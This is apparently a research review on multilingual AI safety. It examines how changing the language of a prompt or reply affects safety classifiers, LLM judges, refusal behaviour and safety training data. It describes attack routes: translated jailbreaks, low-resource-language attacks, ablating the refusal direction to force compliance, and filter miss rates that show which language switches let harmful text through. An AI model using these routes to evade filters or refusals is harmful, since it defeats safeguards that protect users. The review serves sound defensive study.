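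In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) translated only the user's request in English records of AI agents' actions. This changed the verdicts of many small and specialised classifiers but hardly affected those of frontier models.

An early version of the HaloGuard 2.0 classifier had a flaw that could be worse under cross-lingual attacks. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 English prompts, each paired with one safe and one unsafe reply. It flagged only the unsafe reply for 13.9% of prompts, both replies for 45.8%, and neither for 40.4%. It never flagged the safe reply alone. They concluded that the classifier relied mostly on the prompt because nearly all the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, and the prompt alone was usually enough to predict the label.

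Such a classifier would probably let through a toxic English completion of a harmless French prompt, even if it handled both languages well. The developers reduced the problem by training the classifier on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. This training would help with any harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful reply, whether or not the reply is in a different language.

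### When the switch is into English

Most off-language replies are in English, the language in which classifiers tend to be strongest. So a switch into English might actually make harmful text easier to catch. If a share $h$ of replies is harmful and the classifier misses a share $m$ of those, the share of all replies that are harmful and get through is

$$h \times m$$

For HaloGuard, $m$ is 22.2% in Hindi and 4.6% in English. If a model switched from Hindi to English, $h$ would have to be almost five times as high to cancel the benefit. The benefit is much smaller for a French speaker, because the classifier misses only 5.8% in European languages other than English. A switch from English to Hindi makes a harmful reply almost five times as likely to get through.

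These estimates assume that the classifier treats a Hindi prompt with an English reply like an all-English conversation, which nobody seems to have tested. They also assume that there is a classifier, and people who run open models themselves often don't use one. Still, the objection holds for the prompts that ARCA found, because writing English instead of French is a poor way to get harmful text past a filter. The danger is greater when a model switches to a language that the filter handles badly.

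### Judges and reviewers outside English

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether replies are harmful, and this judge may be weaker outside English. In the joint exercise, its verdicts differed from those of human annotators most often in Japanese and Telugu, followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was at most 5% in the other four languages, which include English and Swahili, so scarce training data does not fully explain the differences.

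Some of the errors occur because people refuse differently in different languages. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, and Vij and colleagues report that the judge missed a refusal unless it came at the start of the reply. In French, the judge agreed with humans 97% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found a smaller gap. They asked one native speaker per language to rate 400 replies for harm on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave the same rating 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. However, weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was slightly higher in Chinese (0.75) and Hindi (0.73) than in English (0.72). These results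 do not clearly show that GPT-4o was a worse judge outside English.

*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) warns that judges can give English replies high scores even when the question was in another language. Its researchers therefore gave every wrong-language reply the lowest score.

Human review has a more basic problem, since there may be nobody available who reads the language. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers to check their translated requests, and had no native speakers rate replies in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. If a model unexpectedly replied in Igbo, many developers would have to rely on a translation to understand the reply.

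### What safety datasets contain

The argument that a switch in language reveals a gap in safety training depends on what the training data contains. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. They checked each language separately because a dataset's description can be misleading. A dataset described as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by a single person.

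Some text described as the work of native speakers was translated from English. Measures of agreement between annotators were missing most often for the language with the least data. In one project that put Hausa and Swahili through the same translation process, the Hausa text fell below the project's quality threshold, while the Swahili text passed comfortably. Neither language had any native-language examples about self-harm or sexual content.

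Onuoha and colleagues link these gaps to the continuing success of attacks that span several messages in low-resource languages. The connection is weak. Their main source is a set of tests by Marx and Dunaiski, in which such attacks worked at least as well in English as in Swahili, even though English has by far the most safety data.

The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, which covers 50 studies, also attributes the problem to a shortage of native-language preference data (records of which of several replies people prefer). Its other explanations are uneven pretraining, poor transfer of safety between languages, and tests that overlook local culture.

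Neither the audit's six types of gap nor the review's list of causes covers whether a prompt and its reply are in the same language. But where researchers explain how they built their training data, the prompt and reply usually match in language. Deng and colleagues translated each prompt together with its reply, and Lenin and colleagues used only single-language records, including more than a million conversations from PolyGuard's training set.

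Prompts paired with replies in another language do exist outside safety training. *XL-Suite* (2025) has 797 test prompts that ask for a reply in another language, but they test general instruction-following. For safety, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) cites an attack study by Song and colleagues that mixed languages across queries and responses, using 55 source languages, to test models rather than train them. The premise that safety training rarely covers such pairs is therefore plausible, though the leading companies don't publish their training data and may well include some.

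### Changing only the language of the reply

Even if safety training omits these pairs, models may still behave safely on them. Nawal and colleagues came closest to testing this. They gave AI agents harmful requests in English, each with the address of a web page in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili that would help with the task. The agents had to answer either in English or in the language of the page.

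The main results come from four closed models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Among requests for which a model opened the page under both instructions, 50.3% of replies were harmful when it had to answer in English and 57.4% when it had to answer in the page's language. The judge also rated English translations of the replies in the page's language, to check whether it was harsher on foreign text, and still found 56.3% harmful.

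Of the replies that became harmful, 52% had been refusals when the model answered in English. This is fairly direct evidence that changing the output language can weaken refusals even when the request stays the same. In the notation of the four-condition test above, the comparison estimates $h_{EZ} - h_{EE}$, the effect of replying to an English request in another language.

The pattern across languages is harder to explain. Harm rose by 12.3 percentage points in Chinese and Hindi, but by only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, a rise small enough to be chance. If thin safety data were the main cause, harm should have risen more in Igbo and Swahili. One explanation is that models write less usable text of any kind, including harmful text, in those two languages. That fits the small open models, for which an automated audit classed 79.2% of the harmless Igbo and Swahili replies as failures or complaints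 about the language, and only 17.9% as real refusals. It doesn't fit the closed models, whose harmless replies in those languages were mostly real refusals. The 1.4-point average also includes a 21.7-point fall in harm for GPT-4.1 in Swahili, which cancelled out increases in the other three models.

Translating the request into Chinese or Hindi, which usually also changed the reply's language, raised the closed models' harm rate by about 21 points. So the reply's language may account for much of this effect, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of requests and the page was in English in one of them.

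Translating only the page produced no consistent increase in harm, so a mixture of languages in what the model reads is evidently not enough to disable its safety training. An earlier result from Deng and colleagues seems to conflict with this, because translating the English jailbreak along with the request lowered ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies to 58.7%, below the rate with everything in English. But the drop was largest in low-resource languages, so they suspect that ChatGPT understood the translated jailbreak less well.

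All of these models changed language because someone told them to or because the request was in another language, not by mistake or in response to a prompt found by search. *IndoSafety* (2025) offers a little evidence on unrequested switches. It checked the language of three models' replies to prompts in Indonesian and related languages, and found that most replies, safe or unsafe, were in the right language. If switching were a strong sign of failed safety training, it would probably be noticeably more common among the unsafe replies.

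### How far English safety training carries over

A stronger objection is that models don't need safety examples for every pair of languages if refusal works through a mechanism that the languages share. Researchers look for this mechanism by comparing a model's average hidden state on harmful and harmless prompts:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This difference is called the refusal direction. Removing it from the hidden states makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse more. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tests whether a direction computed from one language works in others. Removing a direction computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai almost eliminated refusals across the languages tested.

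Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages:

| Language | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% |

In English, the model complied with 4.9% of the requests. Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the rates for Bashkir and Tajik may include many replies that misunderstood the request. Even so, adding the English direction roughly halved those rates. The model can evidently refuse in these languages to some extent, but the request often doesn't trigger a refusal. Its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts were also much harder to tell apart in Bashkir and Tajik than in English.

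This suggests that a large part of the problem comes from the language of the prompt. A model that recognises a harmful request in French should usually be able to refuse it in English too. The objection is therefore serious for well-supported languages, although the 12-point rise in Chinese and Hindi shows that the protection isn't complete. It is much weaker for Bashkir and Tajik.

An innocent French prompt with a toxic English completion is a different case, because the prompt contains no harmful request to recognise. The closest evidence is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), which used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected completions. Although the pairs were only in English, toxicity in open-ended text also fell in 17 other languages. The effect was strongest in languages where the model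 was good at matching sentences with their English translations. If toxicity falls in both the original language and the new one, switching between them exposes less of it. But the study did not cover completions that change language.

### Multilingual safety training and its costs

The obvious remedy is to add safety examples in more languages. Deng and colleagues tested this with a method called Self-Defence. They created 50 English examples, 30% about unsafe requests and the rest about general ones, had ChatGPT translate them into nine other languages, and fine-tuned it on all 500. The rate of unsafe replies to plain requests fell by 6.24 percentage points, to 3.95%. With an English jailbreak added, the rate fell by 20.92 points, but 60.00% of replies were still unsafe.

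When the researchers increased the share of unsafe examples in the training data, ChatGPT became safer but less accurate on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. They suspect accuracy fell because the refusals in the data were too short, since most just declined and gave a brief reason. More detailed refusals might reduce this loss of accuracy, but the researchers didn't test this.

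Self-Defence also doesn't cover prompts and replies in different languages, because it translates whole examples. With ten languages, that covers only 10 of the 100 possible combinations of prompt and reply language. Translating prompts and replies separately would cover the other 90, and would turn 50 examples into 5,000. But this could easily backfire, since mismatched pairs probably taught early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to switch to Russian. The mismatched examples would need an explicit instruction about which language to reply in, so that the model learns to refuse in both languages without learning to switch on its own.

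Newer methods aim to use less data. The 2026 review describes MPO, which tries to equalize the reward gap between safe and unsafe outputs across languages without needing preference pairs in each one. A consistency method instead pushes a model's representations of the same content in different languages to point in the same direction. For Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, researchers reduced toxicity by 99% by combining ordinary fine-tuning with KTO, which needs only replies marked as good or bad.

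Training on another model's refusals is riskier. In one study in the review, it improved resistance to jailbreaks only after the researchers removed ambiguous refusals. Without that filtering, it raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points. Another study found that fine-tuning a model on a new language can weaken its safety training, even when the data is harmless.

Data quality may matter more than quantity. Kanepajs and colleagues cite a study in which 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut jailbreak success by more than half. They also mention telling a model to "think in English", which may make it safer but less useful for questions that depend on the local language.

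### Checking both the prompt and the reply

Filters can be improved without retraining the model, and it is especially useful to check replies as well as prompts. On English benchmarks, HaloGuard's prompt classifier misses 9.5% of harmful prompts, and its reply classifier misses 19.5% of harmful replies. If the errors were independent, a harmful prompt with a harmful reply would get past both only 1.9% of the time. When a French prompt is innocent, only the reply classifier can catch a harmful reply.

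Using both classifiers causes more false alarms. They wrongly flag 4.3% and 14.3% of the harmless texts in their benchmarks, which would give a combined rate of about 18% if the errors were independent. These benchmarks are full of borderline cases, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. The reply classifier works while the model is still writing, so the user may see some harmful text before the classifier intervenes, unless the developer holds back a few words at a time.

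A developer can translate text in low-resource languages into English before classifying it. The review cites a study in which translating first worked better than multilingual classifiers for most of these languages. But translation takes time and can soften or lose the harmful meaning.

A language identification model could also check whether the reply is in the language the user wanted, though it would make mistakes on short or mixed-language text. Decoding methods such as *Language Confusion Gate* already prevent many accidental switches between scripts. Mismatches are too common and usually too harmless to justify blocking the reply. Having the model rewrite the reply in the right language would make more sense, and the person who received advice in Russian would have needed that too.
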